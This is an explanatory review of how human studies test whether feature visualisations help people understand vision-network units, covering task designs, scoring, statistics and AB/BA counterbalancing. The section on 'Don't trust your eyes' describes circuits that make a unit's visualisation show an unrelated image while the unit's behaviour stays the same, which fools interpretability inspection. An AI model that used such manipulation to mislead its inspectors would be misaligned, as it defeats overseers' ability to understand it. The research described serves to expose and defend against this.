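# Counterbalanced user studies of feature visualisations: AB/BA designs, controls and interpretability ratings

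## Feature visualisations and why they are tested on people

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that shows what one part of an artificial neural network responds to. Researchers make it by starting from random noise and gradually changing the pixels until that part of the network responds strongly. The technique dates from 2009 and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers examine the internal parts of trained networks to try to explain how they reach their outputs. Whether the images help anyone understand a network depends on people as well as the network, and a small body of research has examined this through controlled experiments.

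### Units and their activations

An image network passes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer computes many numbers from those in the layer before it, and the last layer produces an answer, such as the probability that the picture shows a Labrador. A unit is a part of a layer that computes one of these numbers, and its activation is the number it computes for a particular picture. In the simplest case, the unit multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero.

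Many of these studies use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across a picture and produce one number at each position. In these networks, "unit" can mean a single neuron (the filter at one position) or a channel, also called a feature map (the filter at all positions). *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses the channel as its unit and averages over the channel's positions, so that each picture gives one activation.

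A single neuron or channel may respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Newer studies therefore often explain directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, found with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE's encoder turns a layer's activations $e$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder reconstructs the activations as $e \approx \sum_k z_k d_k$ plus a constant, where $d_k$ is the $k$-th direction and $z_k$ is its activation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with ten times as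 many directions as the layer has dimensions (7,680 directions for most of the models) and allowed only 38 to be active for each image patch.

Researchers still disagree about whether people find these directions easier to understand than neurons. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the results as inconclusive and note that vision SAEs are very often judged by reconstruction error or sparsity, without user studies. In their own experiments, the standard interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another, so it's unclear which of them could replace a human participant.

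### From noise to image

The standard method is activation maximisation. Write $a(x)$ for the unit's activation on an image $x$. The gradient $\nabla a(x)$ gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The procedure computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla a(x_t)$$

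where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Take a toy unit that looks at two pixels with brightness $p$ and $q$ and computes $3p - 2q$. Its gradient is $(3, -2)$. Starting from $p = q = 0.5$, where the activation is 0.5, one step with $\eta = 0.1$ gives $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.3$, and the activation climbs to 1.8. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, which is why the procedure has to recompute it at every step.

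Optimising an image to excite a unit, without further constraints, produces fine-grained noise to which the unit responds very strongly but in which a person can make out almost nothing. The remedies are known collectively as regularisation. Olah and colleagues shift, rescale and slightly rotate the image before each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes can build up. They also adjust the image by spatial frequency instead of pixel by pixel, which limits the finest detail. Other researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or generate the image with a model trained on photographs. Using a generative model gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear what came from the unit and what came from the generative model.

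Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that current methods still produce repetitive patterns and artefacts, especially on larger and newer architectures. To reduce these, they adjust the synthetic image until the activations it causes inside the network are distributed like those of real photographs. This plausibly makes the images clearer, but it also adds more structure from outside the unit.

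A much simpler alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and show the top few. Experimenters call these natural reference images when they serve as the explanation in a study. The usual argument against them is that things occur together in photographs. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so it is hard to tell from a row of dog photographs which of the two the unit responds to, whereas an optimised image might contain only eyes.

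The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't always hold. For one unit, Olah and colleagues obtained an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several deliberately different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description. The photographs broadly supported this description, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that natural images served people better than feature visualisations.

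### Why looking at the pictures is not a test

Most readers see feature visualisations as figures in articles, where authors choose which images to show. A network has thousands of units, and a few striking images may not represent the rest. To check this, Borowski and colleagues tested people both on channels picked for their clarity and on channels drawn at random. People did slightly better on the picked channels, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment had only ten participants and could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

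The features that make a regularised image legible may come more from the regularisation than from the unit. The optimal input can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell an example from Ferenc Huszár in which a neuron responds to random static. A method that looks for the neuron's single best input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

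In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) deliberately made feature visualisations misleading. They added a small circuit to a network so that a unit that responds to feathers in photographs produces a visualisation of a doughnut. The circuit distinguishes photographs from images under optimisation and routes them differently. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A viewer would have found the doughnut perfectly clear but been wrong about the unit. This manipulation requires access to the model, and Geirhos and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They also examined ordinary networks and found that visualisations and natural images pass through the layers along largely different paths.

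Someone who only looks has no way to notice any of this, because nothing in the exercise can come out wrong. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a vivid graphic can produce a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful, and that it can work on a researcher like a Rorschach blot, confirming what he or she already believed. Colin and colleagues have some evidence that the feeling and the understanding come apart. Of the six models whose features they showed to people, DINOv2 drew the most confident descriptions, and it came last when participants had to point to where a feature would appear in a new image. (Average confidence varied little between the models, from 3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale, so its top place shouldn't carry much weight.)

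A description that someone reads off a visualisation is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, treats all such descriptions as hypotheses until someone has validated them. Validation with people is rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched for papers on explainable AI, the wider field that includes this work, and found 18,254, of which 128 (0.7%) had run some form of human study. The count depends on the search terms and probably misses some studies, but it would have to miss a great many before human validation stopped looking rare.

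### A task with a right answer

Most visualisation studies take their approach from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much evaluation of interpretability relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed several tasks for human participants. In one of them, forward simulation, a person is given an explanation and an input and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. If the explanation conveys how the model behaves, the person should predict better with it than without it.

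The task needs care because an explanation can give away the answer. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gives the example of LIME, whose explanations include a predicted probability, so a participant can read off the model's likely output without understanding the model. For a unit inside an image network, participants predict its activation, and the equivalent mistake would be to ask about a photograph that was already part of the explanation.

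In a trial for a channel that responds to dog faces, laid out as in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, one side of the screen might show nine images that activate the channel strongly and the other side nine that activate it as little as possible. These reference images are the explanation. If they are feature visualisations, the strongly activating ones might show swirls of fur, wet noses and eyes in odd places. In the middle are two query images, which are photographs the participant hasn't seen before, such as a terrier on a sofa and a bicycle against a wall. One activates the channel strongly and the other hardly at all, and the experimenter knows which is which because the network has computed both activations. The participant responds by clicking on the terrier. In the original experiment, people clicked on one of three numbers beside the image, so the click also recorded how sure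 they were.

Participants need no training in machine learning for this task. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a related task online without mentioning activations. They told people that a machine "favoured" some images over others.

Each choice is scored as right or wrong regardless of what the participant thinks the channel responds to. This is the strength of the method but also a limitation, because participants who think "dogs", "fur" or "animals" will all choose the terrier over the bicycle. If a cat replaced the bicycle, those who think "fur" or "animals" would struggle to choose. Borowski and colleagues took their query images from the two extremes of activation because they wanted to measure the best performance people could reach. Their accuracies are therefore closer to an upper bound on how helpful the reference images are than to a typical value.

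A participant might also choose the terrier just because animals attract attention, so one correct answer is not evidence that the visualisation helped. Studies therefore compare conditions, which are versions of the same trial with different materials. For example, one condition might use feature visualisations as references, another natural images, and a third no references. The benefit of the visualisation is the difference in accuracy between the condition that includes it and one that doesn't.

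This kind of task is called a forced choice because the participant must pick one of the two query images. Blind guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%, the chance level. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" differently, to mean asking people which of two explanations they think is better.)

Observed accuracy varies around the true value, and a confidence interval is a measure of how much. If researchers could repeat a study many times and compute a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Suppose participants give 100 answers and 60 are right. The standard formula, $0.6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100}$, gives an interval from 50.4% to 69.6%, just above the chance level of 50%. With 25 answers and the same accuracy, the interval runs from about 41% to 79%, so the researchers could not rule out guessing. The formula also assumes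 that the answers are independent, which is doubtful when many of them come from the same person.

Experimenters also have to decide whether each participant sees every condition (a within-subject comparison) or only one (a between-subject comparison). An experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used both: each of its 174 participants worked with one visualisation condition (between-subject) but with units from all three networks in the study (within-subject). A between-subject comparison can go wrong if one group happens to contain sharper or more patient people. A within-subject comparison avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves, but people may improve with practice or tire, so the order of the conditions matters. The simplest way to address this is the AB/BA design, in which half the participants take the two conditions in the opposite order.

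Choices like these can decide which network appears more interpretable. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reported in 2023 that people predicted the units of ResNet-50 with 83% accuracy and those of ViT-B/32 with 80%, which makes ResNet-50 the more interpretable. Colin and colleagues then reran the task with nearly uninformative images in place of the strongly activating references. Accuracy should have dropped to chance, 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Even the lower figure was above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.3% to 55.9%. Measured from these baselines, ViT-B/32 leads by three or four points. That lead is about as large as the uncertainty in the baselines, so it is too small to settle which network is more interpretable. But the ranking reversed without any change to the networks or the original answers. Which parts of a study's design can reverse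 its result in this way, and how large does a change in each have to be?

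## What participants are asked to do: choose, point, describe or rate

After looking at a feature visualisation, a participant can choose between two new images, click on a location in one of them, describe the unit in words, or rate how clear the visualisation is. An experimenter can score a choice or a click against the network's activations, and can compare a description with photographs that activate the unit. A rating cannot be checked in these ways because it records only the participant's opinion.

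### Choosing between two images

A forced choice doesn't require participants to put what they have understood into words. Someone who recognises the same texture in several images but can't name it can still choose correctly.

Colin and colleagues object that participants can find the answer by elimination. In one of their examples, the images that barely activate a unit make it obvious that it is not a corn detector, but the images that strongly activate it are hard to sum up. If one of the query images shows corn, a participant can reject it and pick the other without knowing what activates the unit. The above-chance accuracies in their control experiment suggest that people do something like this, and that it works better for some networks than for others.

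How much this matters depends on the comparison. If a study compares two kinds of visualisation on the same units, and both conditions include the same weakly activating photographs, elimination should help both about equally, unless accuracy is already close to 100%. If a study compares networks, elimination may help with one more than another, since each network has its own weakly activating images.

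A choice task can also be too easy to separate the methods being compared. Görgün and colleagues compared their method, VITAL, with three others in a study with 42 participants, who chose an answer and gave their confidence on a scale up to 3. The other methods were the standard one of Olah and colleagues; MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency to that of a typical photograph and optimises only the arrangement; and DeepInversion, which also uses statistics of the network's internal activations. For class units (last-layer units that stand for a category such as "espresso"), participants were right every time with both VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% of the time with MACO and 90.5% with the standard method. With VITAL and DeepInversion both at 100%, accuracy on this task can't show whether they differ. Average confidence, which is subjective, was higher for VITAL (2.81) than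 for DeepInversion (2.62).

For units deeper inside the network, where DeepInversion does not apply, accuracy was 95.2% with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the standard method. The design and the percentages imply 126 answers per method, so VITAL led MACO by eight answers. Even if the answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 13 percentage points. VITAL is probably better on this task, but the evidence is weak because there were only nine units and the task was so easy.

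### Pointing to where a unit responds

Colin and colleagues used one query image instead of two, so there was no second image to rule out. Participants studied an explanation of a unit, then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the unit to respond. The task measures what the researchers call localizability.

They compared six vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and process them together. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with accompanying text. All four foundation models are about the size of ViT-B, so ViT-B is the natural baseline.

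The units were SAE directions from the end of each network. To get comparable units, Colin and colleagues sampled one photograph for each of 559 broad categories and took the three directions that mattered most to each model's classification of it. This gave 1,677 trials per model but only 545 to 1,305 different directions, because some came up repeatedly. Based on a pilot, they had decided to test many units instead of collecting repeated judgements of a few. They excluded directions active on more than 10% of patches. The results therefore describe fairly selective directions that the classifier relies on, which may be easier to understand than a random sample.

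Each explanation had three parts: a MACO visualisation, nine photographs that activate the unit strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the unit responds. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the activation changes. Because every participant saw all three parts, the study can compare models but cannot show how much the MACO visualisation contributed.

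RISE also produced a heatmap of the query photograph, which served as the answer key. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's mean. The localizability score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

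A click on a spot with exactly average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest spot scores 1. Suppose a unit responds to a small region, so that 80% of the pixels lie below the mean and $p_\mu = 0.8$. A click at percentile $p = 0.95$ scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.2 = 0.875$, and a click at $p = 0.6$ scores $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.375$. For a more diffuse unit with $p_\mu = 0.5$, a click at $p = 0.6$ would score 0.6. The score is higher because the participant has landed on a moderately active part of the diffuse unit's region, whereas a click at the same percentile misses the small region.

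Random clicking doesn't always average 0.5, the score Colin and colleagues describe as chance. A random click falls below the mean with probability $p_\mu$, in which case it scores 0.25 on average. Clicks that don't fall below the mean average 0.75. The overall average is therefore $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.5 for the diffuse unit and 0.35 for the compact one. This slightly disadvantages models with compact units.

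People also don't click at random. Photographs usually have a main object, and a participant who ignored the explanation and clicked on that object would often score higher than someone clicking at random. The instructions warned that the target was not necessarily about the main object, which may have reduced this tendency, but the formula doesn't correct for it.

The researchers recruited about 440 people through the online platform Prolific and paid each $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes of work. They analysed data from the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four attention checks correctly and did not take an unusual amount of time. These participants gave about 13,400 responses, including 4,470 descriptions of units; the rest were clicks. The practice rule removes some people who find the task hard, so the absolute scores are probably a little higher than an ordinary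 viewer's.

### Describing a unit in words

The description task is closest to what researchers do when they look at a visualisation. Participants saw the same three-part explanation, wrote one sentence about what the unit represents and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues call this semanticity. Two people may click on the same ear when one is thinking "ears" and the other "brown fur", and written descriptions can reveal such differences.

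Unfortunately, no one has the correct sentence to compare the answers with. Colin and colleagues therefore used two indirect scores. The first, plausibility, is a measure of how well the description fits the photographs. They cut a small square around the strongest response in each of the nine photographs. They then used a version of CLIP to convert the squares and the sentence into embeddings, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when a text fits an image. If $t$ is the embedding of the text and $c_i$ that of the $i$-th square, then

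$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \cos(t, c_i)$$

where the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In practice, CLIP places texts and images some distance apart. Scores ranged only from 0.13 to 0.35, and texts paired with images from other units averaged 0.19. A plausibility of 0.27 is therefore quite good.

The squares matter because vague answers score too well on whole photographs. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 on the whole photographs, but on the squares "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29.

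The second score, agreement, measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit are. A language model embeds each description, and the score is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs. If three people write "dog's ear", "floppy ear" and "brown fur", and the three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, agreement is 0.53. Participants described about 300 units in each model studied, with roughly three descriptions per unit.

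Neither score directly measures understanding. Agreement can be high when everyone makes the same mistake. Plausibility depends on which associations CLIP has learned, and CLIP is also one of the six models being compared. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other encoders. Each time, ViT-B still scored higher than the four foundation models, and SigLIP came last. The choice of scorer is therefore unlikely to have produced the main result, but all such encoders may still give higher scores to nameable objects than to accurate descriptions of odd patterns.

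Another way to check a description is to have the person who wrote it use it. Chiaburu and colleagues had participants name a unit's concept from five images and then mark activations in further images as low, medium or high. Participants took an average of 25 minutes for only two units, which helps explain why larger studies use shorter tasks.

### How the six models compared

The table gives the median for localizability, plausibility and agreement, with localizability multiplied by 100, and the average confidence rating.

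| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement, and the differences were statistically significant. DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings, so a study that collected only those would have ranked it first, but it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

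DINOv2's exact rank is less certain than its poor performance. It trails SigLIP by only 0.4 points on localizability and 0.01 on agreement. Colin and colleagues also rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from HSIC, a different method for locating a unit's response. SigLIP then came last with 57.8, and DINOv2 rose to fifth with 64.9. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second to fourth. The claim that supervised models are easier to interpret would therefore be weaker if it rested on the clicks alone.

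However, the descriptions support it independently, and the three measures give broadly similar results for the models. Localizability correlates at 0.84 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the same gap between supervised and foundation models, but it is closely related work by the same group and adds little independent support.

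The best predictor of interpretability was how concentrated a unit's response is within an image. Colin and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index,

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $x$ holds the heatmap's $n$ pixel values, $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is their sum and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 for a perfectly even heatmap and 1 if a single pixel has all the activation. With four pixels, the heatmap $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ gives $(2 - 1.41)/1 = 0.59$. Across models, the average index correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a compact response gives people something definite to look at. One might worry that a small square also captures more of a compact response, which would inflate its plausibility score, but the models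 came out in much the same order when the researchers scored whole photographs.

Models that group images into the same broad categories as people do tended to be easier to interpret. Matching human judgements of finer visual similarity made no clear difference.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability does not trade off against performance, although their data are compatible with a substantial trade-off as well as with none. None of their correlations between the two was significant, but with six models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.81 to be significant. The correlations with classification and segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. Only those with a third benchmark, on grouping the parts of objects, were near zero.

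### Rating a picture

Ratings are popular because they are quick and work for any unit. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), sixteen students looked at visualisations and judged whether each unit was interpretable, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Borowski and colleagues had participants use a slider to rate how intuitive the visualisations seemed. These scales can capture how much effort a picture takes to read, which accuracy may miss. But a participant can answer "Yes" without settling on a particular interpretation of the picture.

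Some researchers ask participants to describe the images as well as rate them. In a pilot study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described sets of four generated images for 100 randomly chosen units and scored each set from 1 to 4. Nobody saw which method had made the images. The paper's own method, EnergyDPS, came first with both the human and the AI raters.

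Hiding the method's name removes one source of bias, but under the rubric, clearer concepts and "more visually informative images" received higher scores, and these are properties of the pictures. The study also measured how much the descriptions varied, weighting each description by the score its writer gave. A confused rater who gives a 1 therefore has a quarter of the weight of a confident rater who gives a 4. This can make a set look more consistent than it is, because the descriptions with less weight are likely to be the ones that disagree.

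The question that accompanies a rating also affects what it measures. Görgün and colleagues asked three different questions in their main user study, a questionnaire with 58 volunteers. In the first part, participants saw the names of ten classes, each with visualisations of that class by different methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each visualisation reflected the word. In the second, they rated how well visualisations of ten inner units matched photographic crops that strongly activate those units. In the third, they saw visualisations of class units without any hint and had to name what they saw.

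The word in the first part gives away the answer. Someone shown a blurry brown disc with a pale rim and the word "espresso" sees a cup from above and may well give it a 4. Without the word, the same person might have written "planet" or "wooden plate". The rating shows that the picture is compatible with the word, which is much easier to achieve than leading a viewer to it. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the third part as closest to real use. VITAL still received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as its rivals in the first part.

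The second part gives participants no word, but they can match the images by colour and texture without forming any idea of what the unit detects. The task also suits VITAL especially well because, for an inner unit, VITAL imitates the activations of strongly activating crops, the same kind of image that participants saw. MACO, the only other method in this part, has no such target. VITAL again received about ten times as many high ratings as MACO, but some of that difference may reflect what the two methods optimise for.

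All three parts favour VITAL, but the third is the most convincing because it gave no hints, so a leaked word can't explain its result. Each participant picked one of three sets of nine images and named the class shown in each image. The sets used different methods for a given class, and seeing only one set meant that nobody named the same class twice. A text encoder then compared the answers with the true class names. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods, and its 5th percentile was close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

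This kind of naming test works because a class unit has a known name to compare the answer with. Inner units have no such name, so Colin and colleagues had to invent an indirect measure such as plausibility. Visualisations would also be most useful in the middle of the network, since the role of a class unit is already known.

### When a clear picture is wrong

A high rating does not show that a picture is faithful to the unit, and a more faithful picture may sometimes get a lower rating. *Sparks of Explainability* makes a related point about automatic measures of realism. If a network relies on a spurious pattern, an informative visualisation may have to look unnatural, and so may score worse. Human raters could easily penalise the same image.

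Geirhos and colleagues go further and build networks whose visualisations show almost anything they choose. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. In the circuit behind their doughnut image, a small classifier blocks the doughnut unit's signal when the input is a photograph and the feather unit's signal when the input is an optimised image. They could also make a visualisation show the Mona Lisa by storing the picture in the weights of an extra unit.

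Their second technique needs no classifier. Optimised images usually drive a unit to far higher activations than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues replaced a unit's output $y$ with $y + \Delta y$, where $\Delta y$ is zero for photographs and becomes active only at these extreme levels. The optimisation then follows $\Delta y$, which the researchers control. In one layer of ResNet-50, they made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A panel of raters would give all these units practically the same score, even though the units still do different things.

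Different responses would pick up the deception to different degrees. Suppose participants see only the doughnut visualisation of the unit that responds to feathers:

| Response | Likely answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between a feather and a doughnut | The doughnut | Wrong |
| Click in a photograph that contains both | On the doughnut | Low localizability |
| Describe the unit | "Doughnut" | High agreement, low plausibility |
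| Rate the visualisation | Very clear | High rating |

In Colin and colleagues' study, participants would also have seen photographs of feathers and might have noticed the conflict. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining visualisations with photographs and other methods, although they cite work showing that someone with access to a network can manipulate its top photographs too.

Few people have a reason to sabotage a network in this way, so it matters more whether ordinary networks can also mislead viewers. In an unmodified Inception-V1, the different paths that Geirhos and colleagues found were clearest in the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the visualisation of a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of unrelated classes did. They also proved that the problem is not specific to one method of making visualisations. Even a perfect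 visualisation shows only where a unit's activation is highest and lowest, which leaves much of the unit's behaviour unknown.

A one-dimensional example, which follows the proof by Geirhos and colleagues, illustrates this. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and two units both have their minimum activation, 0, at input 0 and their maximum, 1, at input 1. The first stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. The second climbs steadily to 1 by the time the input reaches 0.5 and stays there. A visualisation that shows the two extreme inputs is the same for both units, but at input 0.5 the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. A viewer who predicts 0.5 is off by 0.5 for both, and any other prediction is worse for one of them. With the visualisation, the viewer can therefore do no better than guess halfway between the extremes. Geirhos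 and colleagues prove corresponding results for neural networks in general and for much simpler families of functions.

This seems to conflict with the forced-choice studies, in which people predicted activations well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues give two replies. First, the experiments were easier than the problem in the theorem, because the query images came only from the extremes of activation. Second, a viewer's way of reading visualisations can happen to suit a particular unit. The theorem allows this, and implies only that for every unit a viewer reads correctly, there is another possible unit with the same visualisation that the viewer would misread. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way for viewers to tell in advance which of the two units they are looking at.

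The second reply is right, but it doesn't settle how often the misleading units occur. The theorem concerns every function a network could compute, while people look at the much smaller set that training produces. If most trained units are benign, visualisations could be useful in practice without any guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem. Tests on new photographs can provide some evidence, because they check people's interpretations against actual trained units. Ratings can't, because the doughnut and a faithful picture of feathers could both get the highest rating.

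Geirhos and colleagues did find one hint about which units people interpret well, though they treat it as very preliminary. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the direction of optimisation turned in its first steps, a rough sign of how far the unit is from linear. Units with smaller turns were easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02).

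## AB/BA designs and the assignment of participants to groups

Researchers have to choose between a within-subject and a between-subject comparison, whatever type of response they collect. The choice affects how precise the result is and what can distort it.

### What people gain and lose as their own controls

A within-subject comparison is more precise than a comparison between groups because differences in skill between people largely cancel. Suppose people's underlying accuracy in a forced choice has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each person answers 25 questions per condition. At 80% accuracy, chance adds a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 25}$, or 8 points. If 24 people each work in both conditions, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 8^2 / 24} = 2.3$ points. If the same 24 people are split into two groups of 12, the standard error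 is $\sqrt{2 \times (10^2 + 8^2) / 12} = 5.2$ points. The first study would probably detect a true benefit of 8 points, but the second would miss it more often than not.

In general, the between-subject study needs $2/(1-\rho)$ times as many people for the same precision, where $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two scores. In this example $\rho$ is 0.61 and the factor is about five. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, compared two versions of a tool that explains security warnings in program code. They chose a within-subject design partly because a between-subject one would have needed roughly twice as many participants. By the formula, a factor of two is enough only if $\rho$ is zero, so their estimate is probably low. (The formula assumes that everyone benefits about equally. It also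 counts people and not hours, and a between-subject participant finishes in half the time.)

The first condition in an AB/BA design can change how people perform in the second. Practice makes them faster or more accurate. In Johnson and colleagues' study, the median time per warning fell from 5.1 minutes for the first in a block to 3.7, 2.5 and 1.2 minutes for the next three, though this is partly because only quick participants reached a fourth warning before time ran out. Fatigue makes people slower or less accurate. There may also be a contrast effect, where a murky visualisation looks worse straight after sharp photographs than it would alone.

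Another problem with ratings is that participants can change how they use the scale. Someone who gives the first visualisation 4 out of 5 has little room left when a much clearer one appears, and may rate later ones more harshly. Forced-choice tasks are less affected by this because the correct answer stays the same.

### Two experiments on order effects

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested order effects in two experiments with 713 people in total (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, December 2025). Psychologists call it primacy when people give too much weight to early information, and recency when they give too much to late information. Earlier research had suggested that people who first see a model's mistakes come to distrust it, while those who first see its successes rely on it too much.

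Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing a face and a blue box marking where a classifier had supposedly found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

In the first experiment, 359 people judged the same 40 images, and the model's box was correct on 60% of them. One group saw most of the errors early (40% of boxes were correct in the first half and 80% in the second), another saw most of them late, and a third saw them spread evenly. All three groups placed the box about equally well, with an average overlap with the true position of 0.75 or 0.76. The order mattered mainly on difficult images where the model's box was wrong. On these, people who had seen the errors early overlapped less with the model's box (0.19) than the other two groups did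 (0.24 each). Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect. The participants seemed unaware of it, since the three groups gave the model almost the same ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness, from 3.06 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

The second experiment split the task into two sessions of 40 images, and its 354 participants believed that the model had been updated in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. In the second session, which was the same for everyone, agreement with the model hardly differed between the groups (0.63, 0.62 and 0.61). The groups differed slightly in how accurately they corrected wrong boxes, but the researchers say this may be noise. They suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

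This is reassuring, but Pesenti and colleagues varied when a model made its errors, whereas a visualisation study varies whether people work with or without an aid first. They also shuffled the images only once per group, so the effect of a particular shuffle could be mistaken for an order effect. They needed over a hundred people per group to find a difference of five points, which a ten-person study would almost certainly miss.

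Their remedy for effects within a session is to randomise the order of the items. In a visualisation study, this means shuffling the units separately for each participant, so that the design does not put the most confusing units first for anyone. Shuffling within a block does not control for the order of the conditions.

### Building the AB/BA table

Let A be the condition with the visualisation and B the one without. Suppose people score 80% with it and 70% without it, and practice adds 6 points to the score in whichever condition comes second. If everyone takes A first, they score 80% in A and 76% in B, so the visualisation seems to add 4 points. If everyone takes B first, they score 70% in B and 86% in A, so it seems to add 16.

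An AB/BA design gives each order to half of the participants:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | A: 80 | B: 76 | 4 |
| BA | B: 70 | A: 86 | 16 |

The average of the two groups' differences, 4 and 16, is 10, the true benefit. Practice still affects the scores, but it helps A in one group and B in the other by the same amount, so it cancels out in the average. Counterbalancing means arranging a study so that such effects fall equally on each condition. The order a group receives is its sequence, and the first and second blocks are the periods. Counterbalancing fails if the first condition affects the second by a different amount in each sequence. This is called carryover, and it needs separate treatment in the statistical analysis.

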